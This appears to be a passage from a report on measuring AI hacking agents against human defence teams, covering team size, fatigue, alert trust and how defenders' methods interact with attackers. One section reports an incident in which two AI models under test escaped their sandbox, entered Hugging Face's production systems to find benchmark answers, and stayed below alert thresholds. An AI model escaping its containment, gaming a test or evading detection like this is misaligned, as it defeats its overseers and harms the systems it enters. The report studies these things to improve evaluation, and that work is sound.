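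Buchler and colleagues tried to predict four of these scores, leaving out the chief executive's ranking. They used three predictors: an observer's rating of how well the team communicated and collaborated, the members' years of experience, and the number of roles the members covered between them. They tested whether each predictor was still related to the score after accounting for the other two.

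More roles were associated with better service availability. Better incident response was associated with more experience and fewer roles, which suggests that broad coverage helps with some tasks and depth with others. None of the three factors was uniquely related to the red-team score, which is the closest of the five scores to what an intrusion trial measures.

However, eight teams are too few to show much. The estimated effect of roles on service availability was 1.03, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with no effect. With this sample size, even a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.89.

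Buchler and colleagues also used a lenient standard. They counted a predictor as related to a score when roughly 90% of the plausible values for its effect had the same sign. They ran 12 tests, pairing each of three predictors with each of four scores, and three met this standard. Two or three would be expected to do so by chance even if no predictor were related to any score.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Each team had its own observer, so a high rating for collaboration may reflect a good team or a generous observer. Students listed their roles and experience after the competition, when those on successful teams may have been more willing to claim a skill. Buchler and colleagues also grouped teams by their mix of skills and labelled three teams "expert". The teams appear to be numbered from lowest overall score to highest, in which case one of the "expert" teams finished second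 from last.

At the previous year's competition, contestants wore badges with infrared sensors that recorded how often and for how long they interacted face to face. Defense One's *In cyber defense, sometimes communication is overrated* reports that teams whose members interacted more usually scored lower. Norbou Buchler explained that members of successful teams "already know what to do". This fits the common-knowledge account, in which experts coordinate without talking.

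But teams may also talk more because they are in trouble. If a server fails and nobody knows why, people gather around a screen. In that case, telling them to talk less would not help. The result also varied by task. In the later paper by Buchler and colleagues, more face-to-face interaction went with lower scores for service availability and incident reports, but with higher scores for the business tasks, which arrived unexpectedly and had deadlines.

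The badge study and Rajivan's experiment can both be right, because the badges record when two people face each other but not what they say. A team could spend an hour discussing an attack everyone has seen, or ten seconds passing on the one file name a colleague needs. An evaluator who only counts messages or minutes of conversation would miss this difference.

A later paper by La Fleur and colleagues, *Team Performance in a Series of Regional and National US Cybersecurity Defense Competitions*, combined data from the national finals and four regional competitions. Experience strongly predicted service availability, performance on business tasks and, unlike in the 2017 study, defence against the red team. Training in simulated environments was also associated with better results on these measures.

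This is better evidence than one competition with eight teams, and it makes experience the most promising of these predictors of team performance. It doesn't show that experience itself improves performance, because universities that give students years of practice may also attract stronger students and have better coaches. Some teams may also appear in the data twice, since regional winners advance to the national finals, so the observations may not all be independent.

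### Whether a team's strength lasts

A team's score in one exercise is a good guide to a later trial only if its strength lasts.

In Locked Shields, an annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, national teams defend the systems of a fictional military air base against live attacks. A country's result can change considerably from one year to the next. The US team came last of 19 in 2016 and 12th of 25 in 2017, according to SearchSecurity's *NATO cyberwar games show the U.S. needs more practice* (2017).

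One expert quoted in the article took this as a sign that the team was learning. It may have been, but a team whose rank was pure chance would also finish 12th or better out of 25 almost half the time. A team that comes last has probably been unlucky as well as weak, so its result would probably improve the next year even if its skill did not. The field also grew from 19 teams to 25, and a national team can keep its name while its members change.

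Measuring how long a team's strength lasts would require results from many teams, each with the same members, in two comparable exercises. The correlation between the two sets of results would estimate the reliability of a team's score. Neither Rajivan's dissertation nor Bradbury's thesis reports such a correlation, although teams in both studies completed several rounds.

Training can also change a team's strength. In Project C, a series of exercises by Lincoln Laboratory and other research centres, military blue teams defended a realistic network for five hours against four to six kinds of attack. Staff recorded how many attacks succeeded, how many the team identified and how well it dealt with them. Afterwards they discussed how the team had communicated, including its heated arguments, because they considered communication as important as expertise and tools. In 2015, the US Defense Department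 compared three teams that had completed five weeks of such training with teams that had not. Lincoln Laboratory's article describes the comparison but gives no results.

Exercises like these are good for training but less suitable for comparing teams. When a blue team blocked one type of attack in Project C, the red team tried another, so two blue teams could face quite different attacks on the same network. Bradbury's scripted attacks avoided this problem, but a script can't react to the defenders as a capable human or AI attacker would.

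### Why a team counts as one observation

In the "stuxcom" attack, the third analyst's success depends on whether the second one speaks up. In Bradbury's study, one member submitted a single report for all three. These are team results, so counting them once per member adds no information. The 2017 competition, with 64 participants, therefore provides only eight observations for judging what makes a team succeed.

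In the formulas for comparing agents, n is therefore the number of teams. Suppose agents A and B each face five different teams of six analysts, and the team averages against each agent have a standard deviation of 4 steps. The standard error of the difference between the agents is √(2 × 16/5) = 2.5 steps. If the evaluator wrongly counts 30 analysts per agent, the calculated standard error falls to √(2 × 16/30) = 1.0. An observed difference of 2.5 steps would then look statistically significant, even though a difference of that size is typical between two equally capable agents.

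This mistake is easy to make. Rajivan's dissertation reports the correlation between discussing unique clues and finding attacks as r(88) = 0.38, which implies 90 independent observations, one per participant. But the p-value of 0.038 is correct for 30 teams. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.02 to 0.65 with 30 observations, but would run from 0.19 to 0.54 with 90, making the finding look much more certain.

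Many of the statistical tests in Balkan's study compare individual participants, but the study had only one team in each condition. If the members of the briefed team had improved more, the tests could not have shown whether the briefing or something else about that team caused the improvement.

Individual results can provide some extra information when analysts work separately, as when each judges a different set of alerts. The amount depends on ρ, the share of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between teams. With n teams of k analysts,

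effective number of observations = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For five teams of six with ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 30/2.5 = 12, which is more than the five teams but far fewer than the 30 people. For a result that all members of a team share, such as the time at which the team contained the attack, ρ is 1 and the formula gives five.

An evaluator who can recruit 30 analysts per agent may therefore learn more from ten teams of three than from five teams of six. If performance varied equally among teams of either size, using ten teams would reduce the standard error by about 29%. But smaller teams may vary more, because one weak or silent member has a larger effect on a team of three. Their results are also a weaker guide to how an agent would perform against a large SOC, where the clues to an attack may be spread across many more people.

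## How fatigue and workload change defenders during a trial

Intrusion trials can last many hours, and defenders' performance changes during that time, but the formulas for comparing agents treat a blue team's skill as constant. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, define "alert fatigue" as any of three conditions: analysts leave too many alerts without a decision, they mistake too many harmless alerts for attacks, or their accuracy falls too far as the shift goes on. This definition is useful to a manager who wants to fix all three problems, but it covers several causes that an evaluator needs to separate.

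One reason defenders' performance changes during a trial is the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection when people watch for rare events without a break. It can appear within an hour, even in someone who has slept well and has little to do. The usual explanation is that each decision about whether an event matters draws on a limited mental resource, and continuous watching uses it up faster than it recovers. The sign is that the share of real events they detect falls the longer they watch, while alerts keep arriving at the same rate.

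Overload occurs when alerts arrive faster than defenders can examine them. It worsens performance from the first busy minutes, but performance should recover once the queue clears. Overloaded defenders leave some alerts unopened or close them after a few seconds, and the number of these alerts rises and falls with the arrival rate.

Tiredness from long hours or lost sleep builds up over a day or several days. It lowers general alertness, so defenders answer more slowly and less consistently, even on easy alerts, and a quiet half-hour does not restore their performance. All three causes can lower the hit rate, so an evaluator can't identify the cause from the hit rate alone.

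### Forty minutes of watching

*Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 24 volunteers at a US Air Force base, first presented in a 2014 conference paper. Participants watched columns of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes without a break. New entries appeared at the top and pushed older ones down, and participants had to press a key within three seconds whenever a new entry matched one already in its column.

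The researchers randomly assigned six people to each of four conditions. The display updated 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of the updates contained a match. The table gives the share of matches that each group detected.

| Updates per minute | Updates with a match | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
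| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| Average | | 80% | 81% | 80% | 69% |

Detection held steady for half an hour and then dropped by 11 points. In most vigilance experiments the decline is gradual and starts earlier. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that their volunteers, who received $45 and believed they were doing important Air Force work, kept up their performance through effort until they no longer could. They recommend 30-minute shifts, but the evidence for that is limited because it comes from one ten-minute period with six people per group, and one group did not decline at all.

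The experiment gives stronger evidence about overload. Doubling the update rate lowered average detection from 89% to 66%. The gap was already present in the first ten minutes, when detection averaged 92% at the slower rate and 69% at the faster one. Different people worked at each rate, so practice or fatigue from an earlier session can't explain the gap. In pilot runs, people could not do the task effectively at 24 updates a minute, which is only the boundary between slow and fast rates in traditional vigilance research.

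It is less clear why detection fell at the end. The participants may have become worse at telling matches from non-matches, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or they may have become less willing to respond when unsure. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* cites recent work in which changes in willingness looked like lost sensitivity. False alarms can distinguish the two explanations. For example, an analyst's hit rate might fall from 80% to 65%, after starting with a false alarm rate of 10%. If the analyst has only become more reluctant to raise the alarm, the standard model of signal detection predicts that the false alarm rate will also fall, to about 4%. If it stays at 10%, the analyst has become worse at telling attacks from harmless events. In the Air Force experiment, false alarms were below 1% throughout, which left almost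 no room for them to fall, and the researchers did not analyse them.

The task was also very different from a SOC analyst's work. It needed no security knowledge, and a simple program could have found the matches, as Sawyer and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst who can search logs and test a suspicion has more varied work than someone waiting to press a key, and some complex tasks with varied parts show little or no vigilance decrement.

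### When attacks are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, even if their performance doesn't change over time. In the Air Force experiment, people detected 83% of matches when one update in five contained a match, and 72% when one in twenty did. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested even rarer targets in *Hacking The Human*, the email experiment that Layman and Roden cite. Participants handled 300 emails as part of simulated clerical work. Attacks made up 20%, 5% or 1% of the emails (60, 15 or 3 attacks per person), and accuracy fell more and more steeply as attacks became rarer.

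Real attacks are much rarer still. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks, 1/500 of the lowest rate in the Air Force experiment. The curve can't reliably predict a hit rate that far outside the tested range, but it does suggest that laboratory tests with frequent attacks overstate how well defenders would perform in real work.

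A quiet period may affect defenders even after it ends. Dutt and colleagues trained people on simulated alerts of which either 52% or 12% were real, then tested everyone on a set in which 32% were real. According to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, those who had trained with more real alerts had both higher hit rates and lower false alarm rates, so they had probably learned more about what an attack looks like.

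Adding alerts with known answers to measure how defenders' performance declines during a trial would also change that performance. Sawyer and colleagues discuss artificial signals as a way to keep operators alert, and warn that they also increase false alarms. Using only a few test alerts would limit this effect but give a poor estimate of the hit rate.

### More alerts in less time

*Team-based cyber defense analysis* (Champion, Rajivan and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on workload in defending teams. The researchers had interviewed and observed analysts, and concluded that the analysts' main difficulties were team structure, communication and information overload. They then tried to reproduce these conditions in CyberCog, the simplified simulator that Rajivan and colleagues later used to compare teams with groups.

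In the procedure Bradbury describes, teams of three, who needed no knowledge of security, classified alerts as reconnaissance, a failed attack, an attack or a false positive. They judged 30 alerts in a 30-minute first session and 144 in a 60-minute second session. In the second session, accurate detection fell by 16%, and the teams raised more false alarms, communicated too little and were less aware of the overall situation.

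If three people shared the work equally, each had three minutes per alert in the first session and 75 seconds in the second. Overload is therefore a plausible explanation for the drop, and the rise in false alarms suggests that people didn't merely become reluctant to respond. But every team did the busy session second, so order and workload changed together. The participants had worked for half an hour by then, and the second session was twice as long as the first, so fatigue or boredom could have caused part of the drop. Practice would have improved their performance in the second session, so the effect of workload could also be larger than 16%.

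Half of the teams could have done the busy session first, which would have separated the effect of workload from the effect of session order. Guastello, Malon and colleagues (2014), in *Catastrophe models for cognitive workload and fatigue in a vigilance dual task*, similarly argue that researchers can separate the effects of workload, fatigue, practice and time with a suitable design. Champion and colleagues called their study preliminary, and an evaluator should not use the 16% as an estimate of how much a busy shift impairs a professional team.

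An attacker can also cause overload deliberately. In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) model an intruder who launches low-effort fake attacks so that operators have no attention left for the real one. In their model, the chance that an operator fails to finish handling an alert depends on how much attention is demanded and how much the operator has available, which varies with expertise and stress. They tested the model only in simulations. If it is roughly right, the agent's behaviour is partly responsible for overload, and correcting the score for overload would understate the agent's strength.

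### What operators report after five hours

Few studies have measured fatigue in people doing real cyber operations. Dykstra and Paul's *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)* reports 361 questionnaires from 126 people at four sites of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Participants rated their fatigue and frustration on a 20-point scale just before and after operations, which lasted 5.1 hours on average.

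In Paul and Dykstra's slides, *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations*, average fatigue rose from 6.2 to 9.5 and average frustration from 6.6 to 9.0. These increases are 16% and 12% of the whole scale, but relative to the starting averages, fatigue rose by about half and frustration by more than a third.

Longer operations were more tiring. The correlation between an operation's length and the rise in fatigue was 0.36, so length accounted for about 13% of the variation. The rest came from other factors, such as the operation's difficulty and differences between people. The correlation between length and frustration was 0.21. Operations longer than five hours produced about 10% more fatigue and frustration than shorter ones. Paul and Dykstra conclude that both begin to compound after five hours, but this comparison can't establish a turning point, because a steady rise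 from the first hour would also make long operations more tiring than short ones.

Operators' ratings of their own performance were almost unrelated to the operation's length (r = 0.03). Experienced people may keep up their standards even though the work wears them out, but tired people may also fail to notice their mistakes, and the survey did not measure success independently. The operators were also not SOC analysts. eWeek's *NSA Research Looks at How Stress Impacts Cyber-Security Operations* (2018) reports that Paul compared their work to a red team's, with planned, hands-on operations in which a mistake can have serious consequences. Dykstra and Paul note that defensive work usually involves less time pressure, except during an attack. Since an intrusion trial involves an attack, the survey is reasonable evidence that blue teams will feel more tired after five hours, but it provides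 no estimate of how many more attacks they will miss.

### Who declines, and who improves

Defenders may decline at different rates, which could change their ranking over the day. There is little direct evidence on this, but the results of Sawyer and colleagues contain a hint. In the group with 8 updates a minute and 5% matches, each of the six people had four matches to find in every ten-minute period. Together they missed one in the second period, one in the third and six in the fourth. Only two patterns fit the published average and standard error for the fourth period. Either one person missed all four matches and two others missed one each, or two people missed three each. In both cases, at least three of the six still caught everything, while someone who had been doing well missed at least three of their four matches.

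If all six had been equally likely to miss a match, the misses would have been this uneven only about 1% of the time. But the experiment had sixteen combinations of group and period, so one surprising result is weak evidence that the six differed. It is still a reason to be wary of describing a team's decline by its average, since one first-level analyst who stops noticing things can let an agent through.

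Practice may offset the decline or even outweigh it. In *Nimble Cybersecurity Incident Management through Visualization and Defensible Recommendations*, Rasmussen, Ehrlich and colleagues tested 18 professional analysts in 2010, each with at least three years' experience. The analysts classified 24 alerts, with a target of two minutes for each and a break in the middle, and were significantly faster in the second half. Their accuracy, measured as agreement with the SOC's original classifications, rose from about 27% in the first half to 35% in the second with an unfamiliar diagram of the connections between machines, but fell from about 32% to 20% with a conventional table. The first-half figures are calculated from the overall accuracies, which were 31% with the diagram and 26% with the table.

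The analysts may have been learning to use the diagram while growing careless with the table, but with 18 people and a dozen alerts in each half, part of this pattern is probably chance. Accuracy was low partly because the experiment withheld information that the analysts normally use. Still, an evaluator who recorded only response times would have seen only improvement, when the analysts did not reliably become more accurate as they got faster.

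*The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense* (Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas, 2023) presents a more realistic test, in which participants watch three screens and apply some security knowledge. Performance improved over time when the task stayed at its hardest setting, but fell when difficulty rose from the lowest setting to the highest. The first result suggests that practice can outweigh fatigue, at least for people new to a task. The second has the same problem as the experiment by Champion and colleagues, because the work became harder over time.

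Professionals entering an unfamiliar cyber range are also new to the task. They may improve for the first few hours as they learn the network and then decline as they tire, so agents tested in the middle of the day would face the strongest defence.

### An eight-hour trial

None of these experiments measured hit rates over a full working day, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose an analyst's hit rate falls evenly from 0.80 at the start of an eight-hour trial to 0.65 at the end. It would average 0.78 over the first two hours and 0.67 over the last two. Two identical agents tested in those periods would seem 11 points apart, because the first would get 22% of its alerts past the analyst and the second would get 33% past.

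That gap is about two thirds of the standard deviation among the novices in the Cry Wolf experiment. Recruiting more analysts would not reduce it if they all faced the agents in the same order, so the evaluator has to balance the order across analysts.

Balancing works less well if people decline at different rates. Suppose one analyst's hit rate falls steadily from 0.85 to 0.61 over the eight hours while another's stays at 0.75. The first analyst is better for a little over three hours, then worse. A morning pretest would select the first analyst, although the second has the higher average over the day, at 0.75 against 0.73. If one agent attacks during the first two hours and another during the last two, the first analyst's average hit rate drops by 18 points between agents, while the second's doesn't change. Switching the order for half of the analysts removes the average bias, but the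 uneven declines still add to the error, just as extra agent-by-defender interaction would.

Software agents do not tire, so long trials can favour them. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days on AISI's Zero Energy range, longer than any analyst could watch a network. A large SOC would change shifts several times in that period, so a trial that keeps one team on duty throughout would exaggerate the agent's chances against such a SOC. For a small organisation with a single security specialist, an exhausted defender may be realistic. Shift changes also weaken the defence, because the incoming shift knows only what the outgoing one remembered to pass on.

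Slower agents can also have an advantage in long runs. Suppose two agents each make one noisy move that triggers a single alert. The faster agent makes its move after one hour, when the analyst in the example has a hit rate of 0.78, and the slower agent after seven hours, when the hit rate is 0.67. Even if both start at nine in the morning on separate days against equally rested analysts, the slower agent is more likely to avoid detection.

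## How defenders' methods interact with the attacker's behaviour

Two equally skilled and rested blue teams can catch different intruders because they look in different places and act at different times. If a team's method helps against one agent and hurts against another, the effect is part of the agent-by-defender interaction, not the defender effect.

### Where defenders look and when they act

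Teams that mainly watch network traffic see which machines connect, when, and how much data moves, so they are well placed to notice an intruder that scans the network or sends files out. They may see nothing when the intruder reads a stored password on a machine it already controls. Teams that mainly watch individual machines see the programs and commands that run on them and could catch the password theft, but they can't see what happens on devices that lack monitoring software.

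Teams also divide their time differently. One might spend its first hours hardening the network by closing known weaknesses and removing unused accounts. Another might assume an intruder is already inside and search the logs. Hardening hinders an agent that relies on known weaknesses much more than one that has stolen a valid administrator password.

A team that finds an intruder can cut off its access at once or watch it first to learn how far it has got. Cutting it off early limits the damage but may leave other footholds in place. The water operator in CISA's exercise isolated infected computers within 20 minutes and still lost its whole Windows domain. Watching longer may reveal every foothold, but a fast agent could reach its goal first.

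Defenders also differ in how much they trust automated alerts. Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alert appears) from reliance (carrying on as normal when none does). *Learning About the Effects of Alert Uncertainty in Attack and Defend Decisions* (Aggarwal, Moisan and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which false alarms affected both, while missed threats affected only reliance. The Eindhoven interns who dismissed the Dridex alert had stopped complying with alerts from one kind of rule.

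Experimenters have measured defenders' trust in alerts. They have also used a simplified game to measure how often defenders act ahead of the attacker, clean up afterwards or only watch. These choices are related to decisions about hardening and containment but are not the same. The evidence for a split between defenders who watch traffic and those who watch machines comes mainly from practitioners' descriptions of their work.

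### A direct attacker and a wandering one

Prebot, Du and Gonzalez (2023), in *Learning About Simulated Adversaries from Human Defenders using Interactive Cyber-Defense Games*, built a browser game to see how people defend a network against different attack strategies. The participant protects seven machines in three parts of a company's network. The attacker tries to get from an employee's computer to the server that runs the company's operations, and the participant loses points for every machine where the attacker gains administrator rights. At each step, the participant can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine, remove an intruder from it or restore it.

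The game has two programmed attackers. "Beeline" starts with information about the network and goes straight for the server. "Meander" starts without it and tries to take over every machine in one part of the network before moving to the next. The researchers recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one attacker for seven games of 25 steps. Only 12 had more than five years' experience in network operations and security and at least a master's degree in a related field.

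Participants lost an average of 56 points per game against Beeline and 35 against Meander. Beeline also disrupted the server about twice as often (0.94 times per game, compared with 0.49 for Meander), and participants took longer to recover it. But the two attackers were equally hard to stop when losses are measured as a share of the maximum possible loss. A defender who did nothing would lose 160 points against Beeline and 100 against Meander, so both groups lost 35% of the maximum.

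Defenders' losses fell with practice against Beeline but not significantly against Meander. Prebot and colleagues attribute this to a short, consistent route being easier to predict. They acknowledge that the Beeline group also had more room to improve, and by the end it had only caught up with the other group. The gap between the attackers therefore depended on how often the defenders had faced them. An AI agent that always takes the same route might look much less dangerous in its fifth run against a team than in its first, while one that wanders might score the same in both.

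The researchers also sorted the participants' actions into three styles. Nearly half were passive, meaning the participant only monitored or analysed. About a quarter were reactive, such as cleaning a machine after the attacker had taken it, and between 15% and 19% were proactive, such as blocking the attacker's next move. Participants who took more proactive actions tended to lose fewer points (a rank correlation of magnitude 0.66), and those who took more passive actions tended to lose more (0.45).

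The first of these correlations is partly circular. The researchers classified actions by their effects, so "preventing a host from being compromised" counted as proactive only if it worked, and a failed attempt to anticipate the attacker did not count. The correlation therefore partly shows that people whose defensive moves succeeded lost fewer points.

Participants with more background in cybersecurity analysed machines slightly more often, and they lost slightly more points (a correlation of 0.27). In this game, analysing a machine uses up a step and does nothing to stop the attacker. On a real network, analysis might reveal a foothold that a quick clean-up would miss, so professionals could do badly in a simplified trial by using a method that works well in their jobs.

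### Attackers that adapt

Beeline and Meander follow fixed rules, whereas an AI agent can change its plan when something fails. Du, Prebot and colleagues (2023), in *A Cyber-War Between Bots*, suggest that an attacker modelled on human learning can challenge defenders more than a carefully designed optimal strategy does. In that study, though, software played both the attacker and the defender.

Moisan and Gonzalez (2017), in *Security under Uncertainty*, tested 927 people, also from Mechanical Turk, in a much more abstract game. In each of 100 rounds, the defender chose whether to watch for an attack and the attacker chose whether to attack. The buttons were labelled only A and B. One attacker chose at random. An adaptive attacker predicted the defender's next move from past moves and chose the best response. A third used a minimax strategy, attacking in 2 out of 15 rounds on average. At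 that rate, the defender's expected score is the same for either choice.

Everyone started with 200 points. The table compares their average final scores with the best score that a defender could expect.

| Attacker | Average score | Standard deviation | Best expected score | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 156 | 125 | 250 | 94 |
| Adaptive | 132 | 87 | 395.5 | 263.5 |
| Minimax | 67 | 35 | 66.7 | None |

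Defenders scored worst against the minimax attacker, so it was the most dangerous by that measure. But they fell furthest short of the best possible score against the adaptive attacker, which made it the hardest to play well against. By this second measure, the minimax attacker did not test skill at all.

The attackers also differed in how much a defender's score reflected the defender's choices. Against the minimax attacker, every defender had the same expected score, so the whole standard deviation of 35 points came from luck. Against the random attacker, the expected score was 250 points for a defender who always watched and −300 for one who never did, and the standard deviation was 125. The variance between defenders therefore depends on the attacking agent as well as on the people an evaluator recruits.

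Adaptive attackers were more challenging than random ones, as the paper's subtitle says, only when the outcome of watching was uncertain. With fixed, known payoffs, participants averaged 163 points against the adaptive attacker and 159 against the random one. When watching sometimes failed and participants did not know how often, their average against the adaptive attacker fell to 107, while their average against the random one did not change significantly. The uncertain version is more relevant to real networks, whose defenders rarely know such probabilities, although a choice between two buttons only roughly resembles an intrusion.

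Something similar happens when people play the attackers. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior*, participants had the most trouble learning against an adaptive defence, followed by a randomised one.

In the experiments by Prebot and colleagues and by Moisan and Gonzalez, each person faced only one attacker. The experiments show that average results and learning depend on the attacker, but not whether the people who did best against one attacker would have done worst against another. An evaluator would need to know this to estimate the interaction variance.

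### Deciding whether to believe an alert

Aggarwal and colleagues used a two-person game. In each of 100 rounds, the attacker decides whether to attack, a detection system reports a threat or no threat, and the defender decides whether to defend. The defender gains 5 points for stopping an attack, loses 15 for failing to defend against one, and loses 5 for defending when there is no attack. If q is the chance of an attack, defending scores 5q − 5(1 − q) on average and not defending scores −15q, so defending is the better choice whenever q is above 20%.

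Their first dataset came from a 2016 study by Dutt and colleagues with 100 pairs of players. Defenders defended in 63% of rounds without a detection system, and in 60% with one that was right half the time and so gave them no information. They defended in 29% of rounds when the system was right 90% of the time, and in 46% when it was right only 10% of the time. Attackers attacked about equally often in all four conditions.

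Defenders with accurate alerts defended less often because they could save the cost of defending in rounds without an attack, not because they were careless. An alert system that is wrong nine times out of ten is just as useful as an accurate one if the defender does the opposite of what it suggests. Many people did learn to defend more when it reported no threat. In theory, the two systems should lead to the same share of defended rounds, so the gap between 46% and 29% suggests that people find a reliably wrong signal harder to use than a reliably right one.

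To explain these choices, the researchers used a model called instance-based learning. The player remembers past rounds and values each option by the payoffs it brought:

value of an option = sum over remembered rounds of (chance of recalling the round × payoff in that round)

In the model, defenders recall older rounds less easily, at a rate the researchers fitted to the data. Without the model's random noise, the fitted values imply that a single experience from ten rounds ago had about 1% of the weight of one from the last round when alerts were 90% accurate, about 61% when they were 10% accurate, and almost the same weight when there were no alerts. The modelled defenders reacted to the latest rounds when alerts were good, and drew on a longer history when alerts were misleading or absent.

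The model was less accurate on new data. Aggarwal and colleagues recruited another 68 pairs of people and showed alerts in only half of the rounds. The model's predictions for defenders were typically off by about 3 percentage points when the alerts were 50% accurate, but by about 15 points when they were 10% or 90% accurate. The model is a plausible account of how people learn to trust alerts, but it is too inaccurate to replace human defenders in a test.

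The players also learned after every round whether there had been an attack. SOC analysts often don't find out, so their trust may adjust much more slowly. This matters if a team faces several agents in a row. If every move by one agent triggers a reliable alert, defenders may then wait for alerts that the next agent never triggers.

### Alerts that never seemed serious enough

In July 2026, a real intrusion that triggered only minor alerts lasted about four days. Two models that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the benchmark's answers.

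Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes on the blog of the training company SANS that the early probes each fell below the thresholds for escalation. According to SANS's summary of a debrief for security leaders, alerts then arrived over a weekend with the wrong severity, and nobody on call was paged. The most quoted line is "There were alerts. They did not rise to the right level." SANS lists it among the questions asked at the debrief on one page but attributes it to the defending team on another, so it may be a listener's criticism rather than the team's admission.

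Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the defenders' account, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort alerts, and says that correlating the signals revealed the intrusion. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. The accounts are compatible if each alert looked minor and the pattern became clear only later.

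Correlating weak alerts can reveal an intrusion that no single alert would. Suppose the odds of an intrusion are 1 to 1,000, and a weak alert is three times as likely during an intrusion as during normal work. One such alert raises the odds to only 3 to 1,000, which hardly justifies a response. Six independent ones raise them to 3⁶ = 729 to 1,000, or a probability of 42%. A team that judges alerts one at a time would dismiss all six. It might do as well as a team that combines alerts when the attacker makes one obvious mistake, but much worse when an agent spreads its probes out.

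SANS blames the miss on detection rules tuned for human attackers. That is possible, but a patient human could also have stayed below the thresholds, and the weekend rota may have mattered as much as the rules. One attack on one organisation is not enough evidence to separate these causes. SANS also sells courses that address the gaps it describes, and Lee tells readers to discount his enthusiasm.

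The same goes for its advice on decoys, such as fake passwords that raise an alarm when someone uses them. SANS argues that a careful human would avoid them but an agent issuing thousands of commands would trigger one within the first hour. If so, decoys would be a clear case of interaction, since a team that used them would gain more against such an agent than against a person. But Hugging Face had no decoys, so the incident did not test the idea.

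### Two equal agents and a lopsided panel

In a hypothetical test, a team watching network traffic detects agent A with probability 0.8 and agent B with probability 0.4, while a team watching individual machines detects A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.8. The defenders' method could therefore reverse which agent appears harder to detect.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
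| Traffic-watching team | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Machine-watching team | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If traffic-watching teams detect agent A 80% of the time and agent B 40% of the time, and machine-watching teams do the reverse, the two agents are equally stealthy on average and the two kinds of team are equally good. The agent and defender effects are both zero, and the differences in detection rate come entirely from the interaction between agent and team. If an evaluator then recruits three traffic-watching teams and one machine-watching team, and each faces both agents, the panel detects agent A (3 × 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 70% of the time and agent B (3 × 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 50% of the time. Agent B appears much harder to catch only because the panel has more traffic-watching teams.

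Having the same teams face both agents does not prevent this, because it cancels only defender effects that are already zero here. Extra runs would just measure the 70% and 50% more precisely. If both kinds of team are equally common and the evaluator picks four teams at random, the chance of getting two of each is 37.5%. Half of all panels split three to one, which produces a false gap of 20 points, and the remaining 12.5% have only one kind of team, which produces a false gap of 40 points.

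The standard deviation of the gap across such panels is 20 points. The earlier formula for the same teams facing both agents would give only 14, because it assumes that a team's interactions with the two agents are independent. Here the interactions are equal and opposite, so a team that is unusually good against one agent is always unusually bad against the other. Evaluators should suspect a similar pattern whenever two agents leave traces in different places.

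Whether the 20-point gap is an error depends on which organisations the evaluator cares about. If three quarters of them mainly watch traffic, agent B is the greater threat to them, and 70% and 50% are the right detection rates. But many SOCs watch both traffic and machines. If the two methods worked independently, a team using both at full strength would miss either agent with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so it would detect each agent 88% of the time and the interaction would disappear.

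### Rankings that go in circles

In the two-team example, neither the attacker nor the defenders have a choice that is always best. An attacker facing a team that watches traffic should use agent B, but defenders who expect agent B should watch machines. The attacker should then switch to agent A, the defenders should go back to watching traffic, and the cycle repeats.

With three agents, the ranking can become circular. Suppose three teams each face agents A, B and C. The table gives the probability that each team detects each agent, so a lower number is better for the agent.

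| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-watching team | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Machine-watching team | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Team using decoys | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Two of the three teams have more trouble catching agent A than agent B, two have more trouble catching B than C, and two have more trouble catching C than A. A single score per agent cannot represent this cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C.

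Averaging can conceal the problem because it always produces a ranking or a tie. Here all three agents average 0.4, but if a scheduling conflict removes one team, which agent looks stealthiest depends on which team is missing. Without the decoy team, the averages for agents A, B and C become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so B looks stealthiest. Without the traffic-watching team, C does, and without the machine-watching team, A does.

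Circles like this occur only when the agents are similar in strength. An agent that every team detected only 10% of the time would rank first on any panel. That is probably what usually happens when one model is much more capable than another, as GPT-6 Astra was than GPT-5.6 Sol on AISI's Zero Energy range. Interaction matters more when comparing the best agents from around the same time.

A circular result can also occur by chance. If three teams each rank three equally good agents in a random order, the majority comparisons form a circle one time in 18. So a circle in a small trial is a reason to repeat the runs before trying to explain it by the teams' methods.

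### Different winners at Standoff

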